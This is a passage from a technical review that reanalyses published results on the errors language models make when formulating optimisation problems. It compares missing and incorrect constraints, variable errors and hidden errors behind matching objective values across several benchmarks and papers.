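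On ComplexOR both models failed on three problems, so the 66.7% share represents two answers. On OptMATH-Bench the accuracies imply 79 failures for DeepSeek-V3 and 90 for GPT-4o, but the shares for the three causes match neither total. They match 5, 13 and 3 out of 21, so the team may have sorted only a sample. Of the three columns, only IndustryOR has both a reasonable size and a count that agrees with the rest of the paper.

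The meaning of "coding errors" also seems to have changed. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues use the term for code that still has errors after debugging. *OptiTree* reports that all of its ComplexOR programs ran, with either language model, but classifies one of the three failures there as a coding error. On IndustryOR, it lists three coding errors, but only one DeepSeek-V3 program failed to run. Unless the failure table comes from separate runs, some of these errors must be in code that runs but does not implement the formulation.

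### What the Opt-Verifier percentages are shares of

Opt-Verifier uses language models to check a finished formulation by comparing it with the standard form of the problem and judging whether the solution makes sense. The error table in *Opt-Verifier* lists missing constraints at 37.3% on NL4Opt and 20.0% on MAMO ComplexLP, and failed debugging at 51.8% and 40.0%. Its caption is only "The proportion of errors", with no language model, system or count given.

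The NL4Opt percentages must be shares of failures or of errors, not of all problems. Failed debugging alone accounts for 51.8%, while the highest failure rate the paper reports on NL4Opt is 38.8%, for GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt on a cleaned version of the dataset. The ComplexLP percentages could be shares of all problems, since the plain prompt fails on 72.1% of them, but the two columns presumably use the same denominator.

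It is less clear which system produced these failures. The smallest total that gives both 37.3% and 51.8% is 83 answers, with 31 and 43 in the two groups. The older system Chain-of-Experts also gets 83 NL4Opt problems wrong with GPT-4o-mini. But it fails on 117 ComplexLP problems, and no whole number out of 117 gives 20.0%. The match may be a coincidence, and neither percentage can safely be attributed to a particular system.

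The two rows may also overlap. If they do not, 40% of the ComplexLP errors belong to some cause that the table leaves out.

### MAMO, IndustryOR and OptiBench (ReSocratic)

*OptiTree* notes that the papers that introduced IndustryOR and OptiBench (ReSocratic) score an answer by whether its objective value matches the reference value. The MAMO paper uses the same method. The resulting accuracy figures do not separate failures by cause. Huang and colleagues remark that wrong variable types are common, but they give no rate.

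A rough division is possible for MAMO and IndustryOR, because *OptiTree* reports how often the code ran as well as how often the answer was right. These are the results for GPT-4o with a plain prompt:

| Dataset | Code ran | Correct | Failures per 100 answers | Of these, code did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMO EasyLP | 98.9% | 84.3% | 15.7 | 1.1 |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 97.0% | 41.2% | 58.8 | 3.0 |
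| IndustryOR | 84.0% | 27.0% | 73.0 | 16.0 |

Code that ran accounted for about 95% of the failures on ComplexLP and nearly 80% on IndustryOR. Some of those programs may have reported an infeasible or unbounded problem, and the others returned a wrong value. Crashes therefore explain little of the failure on these sets, but the figures don't distinguish missing constraints from wrong variables. For OptiBench (ReSocratic), only the accuracy is available, which was 42.3% with the same setup.

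### Is omission the leading error?

In the OptiMUS results, incorrect modelling is the most common cause of failure on all three datasets. The constraint category, which covers wrong constraints as well as missing ones, is the least common on the two harder datasets. The case for omission as the leading cause therefore depends on the OptiTree results, where the constraint category is the largest on every dataset.

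Both papers include ComplexOR, where the share of failed answers attributed to constraints rises from 12.6% under OptiMUS to 66.7% under OptiTree. The number of these answers only goes from about one to two, and the share grows mostly because failures from incorrect modelling fell from about five to none. The papers also use different systems, language models and selections of problems, so even the change from one to two means little.

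OptiTree's notes begin with how to define the variables, so one would expect them to remove variable errors in particular. *OptiTree* reports that on IndustryOR, when the team asked for variables, constraints and objective in turn without the notes, incorrect variables caused over 70% of the errors on medium and hard problems. With OptiTree, incorrect modelling causes 10.9% of failures across the whole dataset. On this reading, most of the constraint share is what remains once the variable errors have gone.

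A worked example in *OptiTree* shows a second effect. A factory needs a certain number of tools in each of ten stages. It can buy new tools or repair used ones, and a repair takes three stages, or one at a higher price. DeepSeek-V3's first formulation has no variable for the stock of tools, which the paper classes as incorrect modelling. OptiTree adds the variable, but the answer is still wrong because the model requires the factory to repair every used tool, even near the end, when the tool would come back too late. The team corrects this by replacing "equal to the number used" with "at most the number used".

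The faulty equation was already in the first formulation. Nobody counted it there, since a failure gets one cause and the missing stock variable was the bigger fault. Repairing the variable moved the answer from one category to the other without creating any new constraint error. So the constraint count can rise along with the constraint share, even when the language model writes its constraints no worse than before. The example is also not an omission, because the constraint is present with the wrong relation. (One could even defend it: the description states that all tools used in a stage must go for repair.)

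Verification can also increase the share of errors that are in constraints. *Opt-Verifier* reports that its check of solutions finds 95% of real errors in variables, 94% in the objective and 79% in constraints. Suppose a language model made 100 errors of each kind and the system repaired every error it found. Five variable errors, six objective errors and 21 constraint errors would remain, so the constraint share would rise from a third to about two thirds. *SemOPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the 40 errors left after its search for better formulations. Of these, 28 are in the mathematical model, and constraints are the largest source of those 28.

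OptiTree's 38 constraint failures on IndustryOR make up 38% of all its answers on that dataset, so anyone using such a system would want to check the constraints first. It is unknown how many of the 38 omit a constraint rather than state one incorrectly, but studies that separate these errors suggest fewer than half. Yang and colleagues found that incorrect elements outnumber missing ones. In the model that Liu and colleagues trained, incorrect constraints were the main fault in 15.5% of failures and omitted constraints in 8.5%. If OptiTree's failures had the same ratio, and this is a guess, about 13 of the 38 would be omissions.

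Counting constraints by machine would not reliably identify faulty formulations, because an answer can reach the right optimal value with more or fewer constraints than the reference. *OptiTree* compared formulations from its own system and others with reference formulations on 100 problems from the OptMATH training set. Its own system matched the reference number of constraints on 68 problems and the reference optimal value on 71, so at least three answers reached the right value with a different number of constraints. For one of the other systems, the figures were 46 and 66, so there were at least 20 such answers.

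Genuine omissions do occur, and *Opt-Verifier* gives a clear example. The task is to send as much water as possible through canals linking nine reservoirs. GPT-4o-mini limits the flow in each canal but leaves out the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must also leave it. The solver then fills every canal to capacity and reports the total capacity of the canals leaving the first reservoir. The problem description doesn't state the missing rule, but GPT-4o-mini writes it correctly when asked for the standard maximum-flow problem, so the error was a failure to apply the rule rather than a lack of knowledge.

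Problems of this type make up a good part of MAMO ComplexLP. GPT-4o-mini solved 16% of them with step-by-step prompting and 56% with Opt-Verifier. Restoring the balance rule probably explains some of that gain, but the system also checks variables and solutions, and the paper doesn't report how many of the original failures lacked the rule.

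## Failed answers sorted by experts into narrow categories

In the OptiMUS list of causes, a missing flow rule and a wrong coefficient fall into the same category. Liu and colleagues separate these two kinds of error. *Automated Optimization Modeling through Expert-Guided Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the prompting system ORThought, also separates them. Both papers find that language models state a constraint wrongly more often than they leave one out. *SemOPT* does not make this distinction, but it breaks down the errors that remain after a long search for a better formulation.

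### Sixteen categories, before and after training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 optimisation problems, half of them new problems based on the model's own mistakes. Stronger DeepSeek models compared its code with correct formulations, identified the errors, and wrote the new problems to require the techniques it had got wrong. During training the model attempted each problem eight times. If some attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning made answers similar to the successful ones more likely. If all eight failed, DeepSeek-V3 repaired only the faulty parts of a wrong answer, and the model learned to reproduce the repaired version. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 62.7%.

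Three experts then chose the dominant error in each of a sample of wrong answers from the model before and after training. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category, followed by the number of answers this implies if the totals are 297 and 283. Each family total is the sum of its categories.

| Dominant error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect decision variables | 12.1% (36) | 15.5% (44) |
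| Omitted decision variables | 4.4% (13) | 10.6% (30) |
| Superfluous decision variables | 7.7% (23) | 8.1% (23) |
| Incorrect variable types | 11.8% (35) | 7.1% (20) |
| All variable errors | 36.0% (107) | 41.3% (117) |
| Incorrect constraint | 11.8% (35) | 15.5% (44) |
| Constraint omission | 10.1% (30) | 8.5% (24) |
| Superfluous constraints | 3.7% (11) | 0.0% (0) |
| Equality confused with inequality | 4.0% (12) | 4.2% (12) |
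| Advanced techniques in constraints, incorrect or missing | 1.0% (3) | 11.7% (33) |
| All constraint errors | 30.6% (91) | 39.9% (113) |
| Wrong direction of optimisation | 1.4% (4) | 0.0% (0) |
| Incorrect objective terms | 12.8% (38) | 4.2% (12) |
| Omitted objective terms | 3.0% (9) | 2.5% (7) |
| Superfluous objective terms | 1.7% (5) | 0.4% (1) |
| Advanced techniques in the objective, incorrect or missing | 2.7% (8) | 5.3% (15) |
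| All objective errors | 21.6% (64) | 12.4% (35) |
| Incorrectly defined parameters | 8.4% (25) | 4.6% (13) |
| Misused parameters | 3.4% (10) | 1.8% (5) |
| All parameter errors | 11.8% (35) | 6.4% (18) |

Constraint omission ranks fifth in both columns. It was the main fault in about one in ten failures before training and one in twelve afterwards. An equality written where an inequality belongs is also an incorrect constraint, and adding that row to the other incorrect constraints brings their share to 15.8% before training and 19.7% after. Before training, then, the model stated a constraint wrongly 1.6 times as often as it left one out, and this rose to 2.3 times afterwards.

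The same figures give some idea of what the broad "missing or wrong constraints" category in other papers contains. Missing constraints make up about a third of the constraint errors before training (30 of 91) and about a fifth afterwards (24 of 113). These proportions come from one small model, so they may not hold for larger ones.

The second proportion is uncertain because the category for advanced techniques overlaps with omission. It covers methods such as piecewise linearisation, which replaces a curve with straight segments, and constraints that apply only when a binary variable is 1. Some of the 33 answers in this category may therefore lack a constraint altogether. For example, in a problem from MIND-Bench, a set of 69 textbook and industry problems that Liu and colleagues released with their model, a company choosing where to open warehouses must open one in Los Angeles if it opens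 one in New York. A formulation without this rule could get either label.

If all 33 were omissions, the share of failures caused mainly by a missing constraint would be about 20% after training, instead of 8.5%. Before training, the same row held only three answers, and counting them as omissions would raise the share from 10.1% to 11.1%. So training either slightly reduced the share of omissions or nearly doubled it, depending on how the experts used this category.

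The warehouse problem also shows which omissions never reach the experts. Its description explicitly states three side rules: New York requires Los Angeles, at most two warehouses may open, and either Atlanta or Los Angeles must open. The cheapest plan opens Los Angeles and Atlanta and costs 4,750 a week. If the formulation lacks the first rule, the third rule or both, the optimal value is still 4,750, and the answer passes. Leaving out the two-warehouse limit changes the optimal value to 4,570, with New York, Los Angeles and Chicago open. An expert who reads only failed answers would therefore see that omission but miss the others.

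### How training changed the errors

The percentages in the table are shares of failures, so they don't reflect that the trained model fails less often. Multiplying them by the average failure rates on the six benchmarks, 51.6% before training and 37.3% after, turns them into rates. This assumes the samples are typical of the failures on those benchmarks. Liu and colleagues do not name the dataset the samples came from.

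| Dominant error, per 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| Constraints | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| – constraint omission | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| – incorrect constraint | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| – advanced techniques | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Objective | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Parameters | 6.1 | 2.4 |

On this estimate, the constraint family's share of failures grew by nine percentage points, although its rate fell slightly. Incorrect constraints rose from 11.8% to 15.5% of failures, but their rate hardly changed. Training removed more than half of the objective and parameter errors, so variable and constraint errors make up more of the remaining failures.

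Three error rates rose in absolute terms. Errors involving advanced techniques in constraints went from 0.5 to 4.4 per 100 answers, omitted variables from 2.3 to 4.0, and errors involving advanced techniques in the objective from 1.4 to 2.0. Liu and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign of better reasoning, because the trained model has overcome simple mistakes and now fails on harder ones. That is plausible, but each answer gets only one label, so repairing the objective can also reveal an existing constraint error. Comparing the labels on problems that the model failed both before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

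Chance may account for some of the smaller changes. With samples of this size, the fall in omissions from 10.1% to 8.5% has a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so the share may not have fallen. The rise in incorrect constraints is also within its margin of error. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger changes in advanced constraint techniques (from 3 answers to 33), incorrect objective terms (from 38 to 12) and omitted variables (from 13 to 30).

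The mix of problems may also have changed. We estimate from the accuracies and dataset sizes that the six benchmarks produced about 754 failures before training and 572 afterwards. OptiBench (ReSocratic) accounted for about 283 of these before training and 262 afterwards, so its share grew from 38% to 46%. Training reduced failures much more on MAMO ComplexLP, from about 139 to 81. A sample of the failures after training would therefore contain more problems with tables and fewer of the kinds that dominate ComplexLP, which could by itself change the errors found.

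It is also unclear which part of the training changed the errors. Training on 3,000 problems built around the model's mistakes gave an average accuracy of 53.1%, against 51.6% for the 3,000 ordinary problems they were built from. The training method affected accuracy more. On the full set of 10,000 problems, imitating worked solutions gave 51.9%, a standard reinforcement-learning method 60.8%, and the team's own method 62.7%. The experts labelled errors from only the last of these models, so there is no evidence that practising on its own mistakes was what changed the errors.

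The scoring rule on the six benchmarks accepts either the integer or the continuous version, so mistaking one type for the other should seldom cause a failure. In the table, however, wrong variable types were the dominant error in 35 failures before training. Some of these answers may have used another type where the problem needed a binary variable, which the rule might not accept. The others suggest that the sample came from different problems, or that the team applied a stricter rule when choosing it.

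### Counting every error in a failed answer

Yang and colleagues compared three ways of prompting GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step before answering. Reflexion lets it try again after seeing feedback on an earlier attempt. ORThought has it follow an operations-research expert's method. The model decides what to maximise or minimise and whether each variable is continuous, integer or binary, then collects each kind of constraint, such as resource limits and operating requirements, before writing the mathematics and the code.

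The test problems came from NLP4LP (264), LogiOR (92), IndustryOR (83) and ComplexOR (18). The accuracies imply roughly 175 failures for chain-of-thought, 167 for Reflexion and 118 for ORThought. Yang and colleagues counted every error they found in the failed answers. They chart the counts and describe the pattern in words, but don't say who assigned the labels.

With all three methods, constraints had the most errors, followed by variables and the objective. Within each of these parts, incorrect elements outnumbered both missing and spurious ones. The percentages of Liu and colleagues show the same pattern for variables, constraints and objective terms, both before and after training. The two teams used different language models, problems and counting rules, but in both sets of results the language models got required elements wrong more often than they left them out.

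The agreement is more convincing because the counting rule inflates the number of missing elements. Forgetting the lathe variable in the workshop example counts as three missing elements, whereas a wrong coefficient usually counts as one incorrect element. If Yang and colleagues had counted causes instead of elements, incorrect elements would probably have a wider lead.

The two studies differ on which part of the formulation fails most often. For the untrained Qwen model, variable errors (36.0%) are more common than constraint errors (30.6%), whereas Yang and colleagues found constraint errors to be the most common. The counting rules could also explain this difference. A formulation has only one objective but often a dozen constraints, so counting every error leaves more room for constraint errors. An expert who has to name one dominant error is likely to name the badly chosen variable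 that caused errors in several constraints.

Of the three methods, ORThought made the fewest errors in variables and objectives and chain-of-thought made the most, in line with their accuracies. ORThought also made far fewer code errors than the other two. But the number of missing elements varied little between methods, even though ORThought failed on about a third fewer problems than chain-of-thought. If the number was the same for both, ORThought's failures contained, on average, nearly one and a half times as many missing elements as chain-of-thought's.

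An instruction to collect the constraints systematically did not noticeably reduce the number of missing elements, probably because most of the omissions occur in problems that none of the methods solves. ORThought cut the failures on NLP4LP, where the problems are small, from about 66 to 29, but on the larger LogiOR problems only from about 58 to 50. If the omissions are mostly in LogiOR and the harder half of IndustryOR, the gains on easy problems would leave their number almost unchanged. Separate counts for each dataset would show whether this is the case.

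Yang and colleagues also tested the part of ORThought that repairs code after a crash, and the result shows how a coding error can hide a modelling error. Of 31 programs that crashed, the system got 25 to run, but only 11 of those returned the right value. Unless the repair introduced the fault, the formulations of the other 14 were already wrong when they crashed. Before the repair, a scheme that allows only one cause per failure would probably have recorded the coding errors in those 14 programs and left out the modelling errors.

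### Errors that survive a search

SemOPT, also tested with GPT-4.1-nano, generates many candidate answers and keeps the one that a second, smaller model scores as most faithful to the description. The scoring model was trained on pairs of programs, one correct and one that runs but gives a wrong answer. Some of the wrong programs were made by altering correct ones: deleting a constraint, reversing an inequality, changing a limit or dropping a term from the objective. If the first answer scores 0.6 or less out of 1, the system searches in three stages, first for a modelling strategy, then for a mathematical model, then for code.

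After the search, 40 answers were still wrong across IndustryOR, MAMO ComplexLP and ComplexOR. The accuracies in *SemOPT* are consistent with 15 failures out of 42 problems on IndustryOR, 19 out of 111 on MAMO ComplexLP and 6 out of 18 on ComplexOR. These add up to 40, so the classification seems to cover every failure on the three sets.

| Where the error arose | Failures |
|---|---|
| Modelling strategy | 9 |
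| Mathematical model: constraints | 15 |
| Mathematical model: decision variables | 7 |
| Mathematical model: objective | 4 |
| Mathematical model: parameters | 2 |
| Solver code | 3 |

Constraint errors account for 15 of the 40 failures, or 37.5%, and for nearly 9% of all 171 answers. They are the largest group within the mathematical model, but they may not be the largest overall. The strategy stage includes defining the decision variables, so some of its nine errors are also variable errors. If all nine were, variable errors would outnumber constraint errors. The paper also doesn't divide the 15 into missing and incorrect constraints, so it attributes at most 15 failures mainly to an omission in the mathematical model.

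Most of these errors remain because the language model never produced a correct alternative. *SemOPT* also reports how often at least one candidate was correct. Those figures imply that 28, 96 and 13 problems in the three datasets had a correct candidate, six more in total than the system answered correctly. Better scoring would not have helped with the other 34 failures, which had no correct candidate to choose. This fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that better instructions leave the number of missing elements about the same, although those 34 failures include every kind of error.

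Asking a language model to reconsider its answer does not help much either. In a separate test on IndustryOR, three rounds of self-reflection corrected 66.7% of what *SemOPT* calls syntactic errors, in which the code crashes or the solver finds the problem infeasible, but only 21.4% of semantic errors, in which the code returns a wrong value. A missing constraint is usually a semantic error, since it cannot by itself make a problem infeasible.

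### Unstated constraints

Constraint errors are the most common kind in *SemOPT*, which attributes this to implicit requirements, meaning conditions that a correct formulation needs but the description does not state. The start-up link in the power-plant problem and the balance rule in the reservoir problem are examples. The explanation is reasonable, but the paper does not report how many of the 15 constraint errors involve an unstated condition. The categories used by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues also do not record whether the description mentioned the missing constraint, so the share of omissions that come from unstated requirements is unknown.

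Another MIND-Bench problem shows the effect of such an omission. A groundskeeper needs fertiliser with 10% nitrogen, 8% phosphorus and 12% potash, and accepts up to half a percentage point more of each. One product has exactly this composition and costs $21.75 per 100 pounds. He wants to know whether a mixture of that product and four others would be cheaper. The description gives the composition and price of all five products and the limits for the three nutrients. It does not state that the amounts in a 100-pound mixture must add up to 100 pounds, because any reader knows that.

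With this constraint, the cheapest mixture costs $21.64. Without it, a solver that minimises cost returns a mixture that costs $21.03 but weighs only 94.3 pounds. This mixture contains the required 10 pounds of nitrogen, but that is 10.6% of its weight, above the permitted 10.5%. The groundskeeper would still learn, correctly, that mixing is cheaper, but he would then follow a recipe that breaks his own limits. The calculation shows the damage from one missing line but doesn't measure how often language models leave it out.

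*SemOPT* gives a different example from real output, GPT-4.1-nano's first answer to problem 37 of IndustryOR. The problem allows a company to deliver unmet demand in a later period, which planners call backlogging, but the description only implies this. The model's answer used the standard stock balance (this period's stock equals last period's, plus production, minus demand) and required stock never to fall below zero, so every order had to go out on time. The correct formulation needs an extra variable for the orders still outstanding.

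Suppose, for example, that a factory can make 50 units a month and has orders for 60 in the first month and 30 in the second. If it can deliver late (backlogging), it sends 50 units in the first month and 40 in the second. If stock can never be negative, no plan works. In the IndustryOR problem both versions ran, so the system had no error to go on and relied on the scoring model to choose between them. The scoring model gave the correct version, which allows backlogging, 0.56 and the other 0.44. A score of 0.56 is below the 0.6 that SemOPT requires to accept a first answer without a search.

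The first answer overlooked an implicit requirement, but the result was a missing variable and a constraint that was too strict. No constraint was omitted, unlike in the faulty fertiliser model, which lacks the 100-pound total. Omitting a constraint can make the reported result too good, whereas forbidding late delivery can only make it worse or leave it unchanged. Omitted constraints and errors caused by unstated requirements therefore need separate counts.

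Counting unstated requirements would also require agreement on what a description implies, and two of these papers seem to disagree about one problem. Liu and colleagues treat whole-number variables as an error in the steak-and-tofu diet problem, the first in MAMO ComplexLP. *SemOPT* counts them as correct, stating that the original description requires food quantities to be integers. The wording that Liu and colleagues print contains no such requirement, though *SemOPT* may have used a different edition of the dataset. The cheapest diet costs $57 with whole portions and $53.90 with fractions, so the two papers accept different answers.

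Results on LogiOR hint that unstated constraints matter most in certain kinds of problem, such as routing. ORThought solved 88.9% of the 12 packing problems but only 21.4% of the 14 routing problems, and Reflexion solved no routing problems. Routing formulations usually need a constraint that stops a vehicle's tour from splitting into separate loops. Problem descriptions rarely mention it, because people assume that a vehicle follows one continuous route. But Yang and colleagues do not divide their error counts by kind of problem, and routing problems are also hard in other ways, so linking the low scores to omitted constraints is only a guess.

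## Expert review of every answer from thirteen models

For *OptArgus* (May 2026), Li and colleagues had thirteen language models each attempt the same 484 problems. Operations-research experts then checked the formulation and code of all 6,292 answers, whether or not the optimal value was correct. They found errors in 2,084 answers, or 33%. Of these, 580 still returned the correct optimal value, so a benchmark that scores by objective-value match would have passed them, and a review of only the failed answers would have missed them.

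### The problems and the review

The problems come from five collections: 229 from MAMO EasyLP, 140 from ReSocratic, 69 from NL4Opt, 36 from MAMO ComplexLP and 10 from IndustryOR. Six experts compared each description with a formulation and working code. They kept a problem only if the description was clear, the reference answer was correct, and the code passed checks under small perturbations. In the workshop example, one such check would raise the labour supply from 50 hours to 51, which would expose a formulation that allows fractions of a table.

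This selection makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it favours easy problems. EasyLP and NL4Opt supply 62% of the set, while ComplexLP and IndustryOR supply less than 10%. The four of the thirteen models with specialised training in optimisation modelling match the reference value on 73% to 90% of these problems. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four on six mostly harder sets, including ComplexLP, IndustryOR and OptMATH-Bench, and they reached only 35% to 57%.

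The experts recorded whether each answer contained an error in the objective, the variables, the constraints or the implementation, which are the four families of the 83-type scheme. Their rule was to count each error only once, so an implementation label means that the code introduced an error that was not in the formulation, for example by reversing a correct inequality.

### Error rates by model

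For each model, the table gives the percentage of its 484 answers that had at least one error in each family. One answer can have errors in several families. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that matched the reference value and the percentage of those in which the experts still found an error. In model names, 4B means four billion weights, the numbers that a language model learns in training.

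| Model | Objective | Variable | Constraint | Implementation | Any error | Value matched | Errors among matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.4 | 14.3 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 85.5 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.0 | 26.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 32.2 | 81.4 | 16.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1.2 | 15.1 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 22.1 | 82.2 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 14.9 | 88.6 | 4.0 |
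| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 20.7 | 80.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 16.5 | 27.9 | 77.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.8 | 39.3 | 3.9 | 12.2 | 46.5 | 70.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.0 | 17.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 84.5 | 5.6 |
| LLMOPT-14B (specialised) | 1.0 | 21.7 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 76.2 | 13.6 |
| OptMATH-7B (specialised) | 2.1 | 11.8 | 15.7 | 3.7 | 28.9 | 83.1 | 14.4 |
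| ORLM-8B (specialised) | 7.2 | 18.8 | 33.7 | 2.3 | 49.6 | 73.1 | 31.1 |
| SIRL-7B (specialised) | 0.8 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 1.2 | 28.1 | 90.3 | 20.4 |
| All thirteen | 1.5 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 33.1 | 76.1 | 12.1 |

Variable errors are the most common, appearing in 17.9% of all answers. Implementation errors are second at 10.7%, but one small model, Qwen3-4B, made 397 of the 675 errors of this kind. Without that model, the variable rate stays at about 18% and the implementation rate falls to 4.8%, which makes constraint errors the second most common kind, still at 9.1%.

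The experts labelled formulation and code separately. Of Qwen3-4B's 484 answers, 94 had variable errors, 40 had constraint errors and 13 had objective errors. Some answers may have had more than one of these, so at most 147 formulations were faulty and at least 337, or 70%, were sound. Only 65 answers were correct throughout, so for this model objective-value match mostly measured whether it could turn a formulation into working code.

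The same calculation gives Qwen3-8B at least 412 sound formulations. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion weights, made no implementation errors, so its 91 faulty answers all have faulty formulations and its other 393 formulations are sound. On these fairly easy problems, the much smaller Qwen3-8B formulated at least as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell behind because of implementation errors.

In all nine general models, variable errors are more common than constraint errors. Yang and colleagues found the reverse with GPT-4.1-nano, but they counted every error in an answer, while Li and colleagues counted each family only once per answer. The variable family also includes some omitted constraints, such as the link between renting the lathe and making chairs.

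Objective errors are rare, at 1.5%, and ORLM alone made 35 of the 92. Wu and colleagues give an example from IndustryOR in which a company sells two pet foods. Subtracting the costs from the prices leaves a profit of 0.65 on one and 0.45 on the other. The model correctly set profit as the quantity to maximise, but it made an arithmetic mistake and used 1.15 and 0.65.

The three Qwen3 models do not improve steadily with size. Variable errors fall from 19.4% of answers at 4B to 9.9% at 8B, then rise to 39.3% at 32B. Between 8B and 32B, the number of answers with a variable error rises from 48 to 190, while the number with a constraint error stays at 19 and the number with an implementation error falls from 80 to 59. All three models attempted the same problems, and the jump is far too large to be due to chance. Li and colleagues remark on the high rate at 32B but do not explain it. Their labels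 do not show whether the 190 answers share one kind of mistake or contain many.

### General and specialised models

Pooling the answers by type of model gives the following percentages. The middle column leaves out Qwen3-4B because it dominates the implementation errors.

| | Nine general models | General models without Qwen3-4B | Four specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective errors | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
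| Variable errors | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Constraint errors | 5.1 | 4.6 | 18.1 |
| Implementation errors | 13.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Any error | 32.2 | 25.4 | 35.2 |
| Errors among value-matched answers | 8.5 | 8.3 | 19.7 |

Constraint errors account for most of the difference between the groups. They are more than three times as common in the specialised models, while variable errors occur at similar rates in both groups. ORLM has a constraint error in a third of its answers and accounts for nearly half of the specialised group's total, but the group's rate would still be 12.9% without it. LLMOPT is the exception among the specialised models, with a rate of 7.0%, which is within the general models' range of 3.1% to 8.3%.

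The contrast is clearer among three models of similar size, Qwen3-8B, SIRL-7B and OptMATH-7B, which have almost the same number of faulty answers (135, 136 and 140). Qwen3-8B has implementation errors in 80 answers and constraint errors in 19. The corresponding figures are 6 and 78 for SIRL-7B, and 18 and 76 for OptMATH-7B. A user of Qwen3-8B should therefore mainly check the code, and a user of the other two should mainly check the constraints, a difference that overall error rates don't show.

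The panel cannot show that specialised training causes constraint errors, because it does not include the same models without that training. SIRL, OptMATH and LLMOPT are built on Qwen2.5 and ORLM on Llama 3, both older than Qwen3, so the age of the underlying model could explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues compared models before and after training, which is a better test, and found that the estimated rate of constraint errors barely changed.

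Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on their harder problems. Of 950 errors in the answers of the same four specialised models, 31.3% concerned balance equations and bounds, and another 14.9% concerned relations between quantities, such as ratios. Of 688 errors from systems that prompt a model without training it, 24.3% were in the code or in the reporting of results. These findings come from an automatic detector built on a language model, so they are weaker evidence than the experts' labels.

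The repairs also give some idea of how large the mistakes were. The repair system makes a local repair where it can, changing only the faulty part. It rebuilds the formulation in cases such as when a variable or a whole group of constraints is missing, or when several parts have to change together. Rebuilding accounted for about two thirds of the successful repairs to the answers of ORLM, SIRL and OptMATH. With a plain prompt, 69.9% of the successful repairs were local when DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the formulation and code, and 48.5% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. Rebuilds were more common for OptiMUS-0.3 (73.0%) and SAC-Opt (79.2%) than for the three specialised models, although these two prompting systems have no specialised training, so the need to rebuild is not limited to trained models. The successful repairs cover only 10% to 15% of the specialised models' wrong answers, and the rest may not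 follow the same pattern.

### Errors behind a matching value

Among the 4,788 answers that matched the reference value, the experts found errors in 12.1%. The rate runs from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5, with 4 faulty answers among 388 matches, to 31.1% for ORLM, with 110 among 354. (One of the tables in *OptArgus* marks the MiniMax results as an "old batch" without explaining the term.)

The workshop's optimum stayed at 1350 without the limit of 40 chairs, and Li and colleagues give other examples of errors that leave the optimum unchanged. A formulation may turn "exactly two" into "at most two" when the best plan uses two anyway, or omit a cost that happens to be zero in the data. Code may leave out a group of constraints that does not affect the optimum. The experts counted such cases as errors because the answer does not correctly describe the problem and could return a wrong plan with other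 data.

Scoring by value can therefore change which model looks best. SIRL has the highest match rate of the thirteen, 90.3%, ahead of Kimi K2.5 at 88.6%. But only 71.9% of SIRL's answers are correct throughout, compared with 85.1% of Kimi's, and SIRL ranks seventh by this measure. Of SIRL's 136 faulty answers, 89 returned the right value, so experts who read only the answers with wrong values would have seen just 47, about a third.

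In this panel, 28% of the faulty answers passed, far more than the about 7% that Huang and colleagues calculated for random guesses on MAMO. Excluding Qwen3-4B raises the figure to 34%, because that model's mistakes almost always changed the value or prevented the code from giving one.

Li and colleagues do not divide these hidden errors into families, but their totals imply minimum numbers for some models. Qwen3-32B missed the reference value on 141 problems and had variable errors in 190 answers, so at least 49 answers with variable errors matched the value. These make up more than half of its 84 hidden errors. ORLM missed the value on 130 problems and had constraint errors in 163 answers, so at least 33 of its matching answers contain a constraint error. At least 23 of SIRL's matching answers contain a variable error, and at least 31 contain a constraint error. Hidden errors therefore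 occur in both families, as they do in the workshop.

Some of these errors may be harmless, since the 83 types include faults that make a formulation clumsy without changing its meaning. Such faults do not change the optimal value, so any that the experts labelled would appear mainly among the matching answers and raise the hidden-error rate. *OptArgus* gives no count of them. The experts found an error in each of the 1,504 answers that missed the reference value, so no correct answer failed the comparison.

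### Detecting planted and real errors

Li and colleagues aimed to build 30 test cases with planted errors for each of the 83 error types, but reached that number for only 35 types. The test has 1,266 cases in all. The first error OptArgus reported was in the right subcategory, the level between family and type, in 47.3% of cases, compared with 43.1% for a single prompt. OptArgus reported an average of 1.2 errors per case and the single prompt 2.2, although each case had only one planted error. The numbers of planted errors don't reflect how often each kind occurs in practice. The test has 271 errors in objectives and 257 in constraints, but in the models' own answers constraint errors are about six times as common as objective errors.

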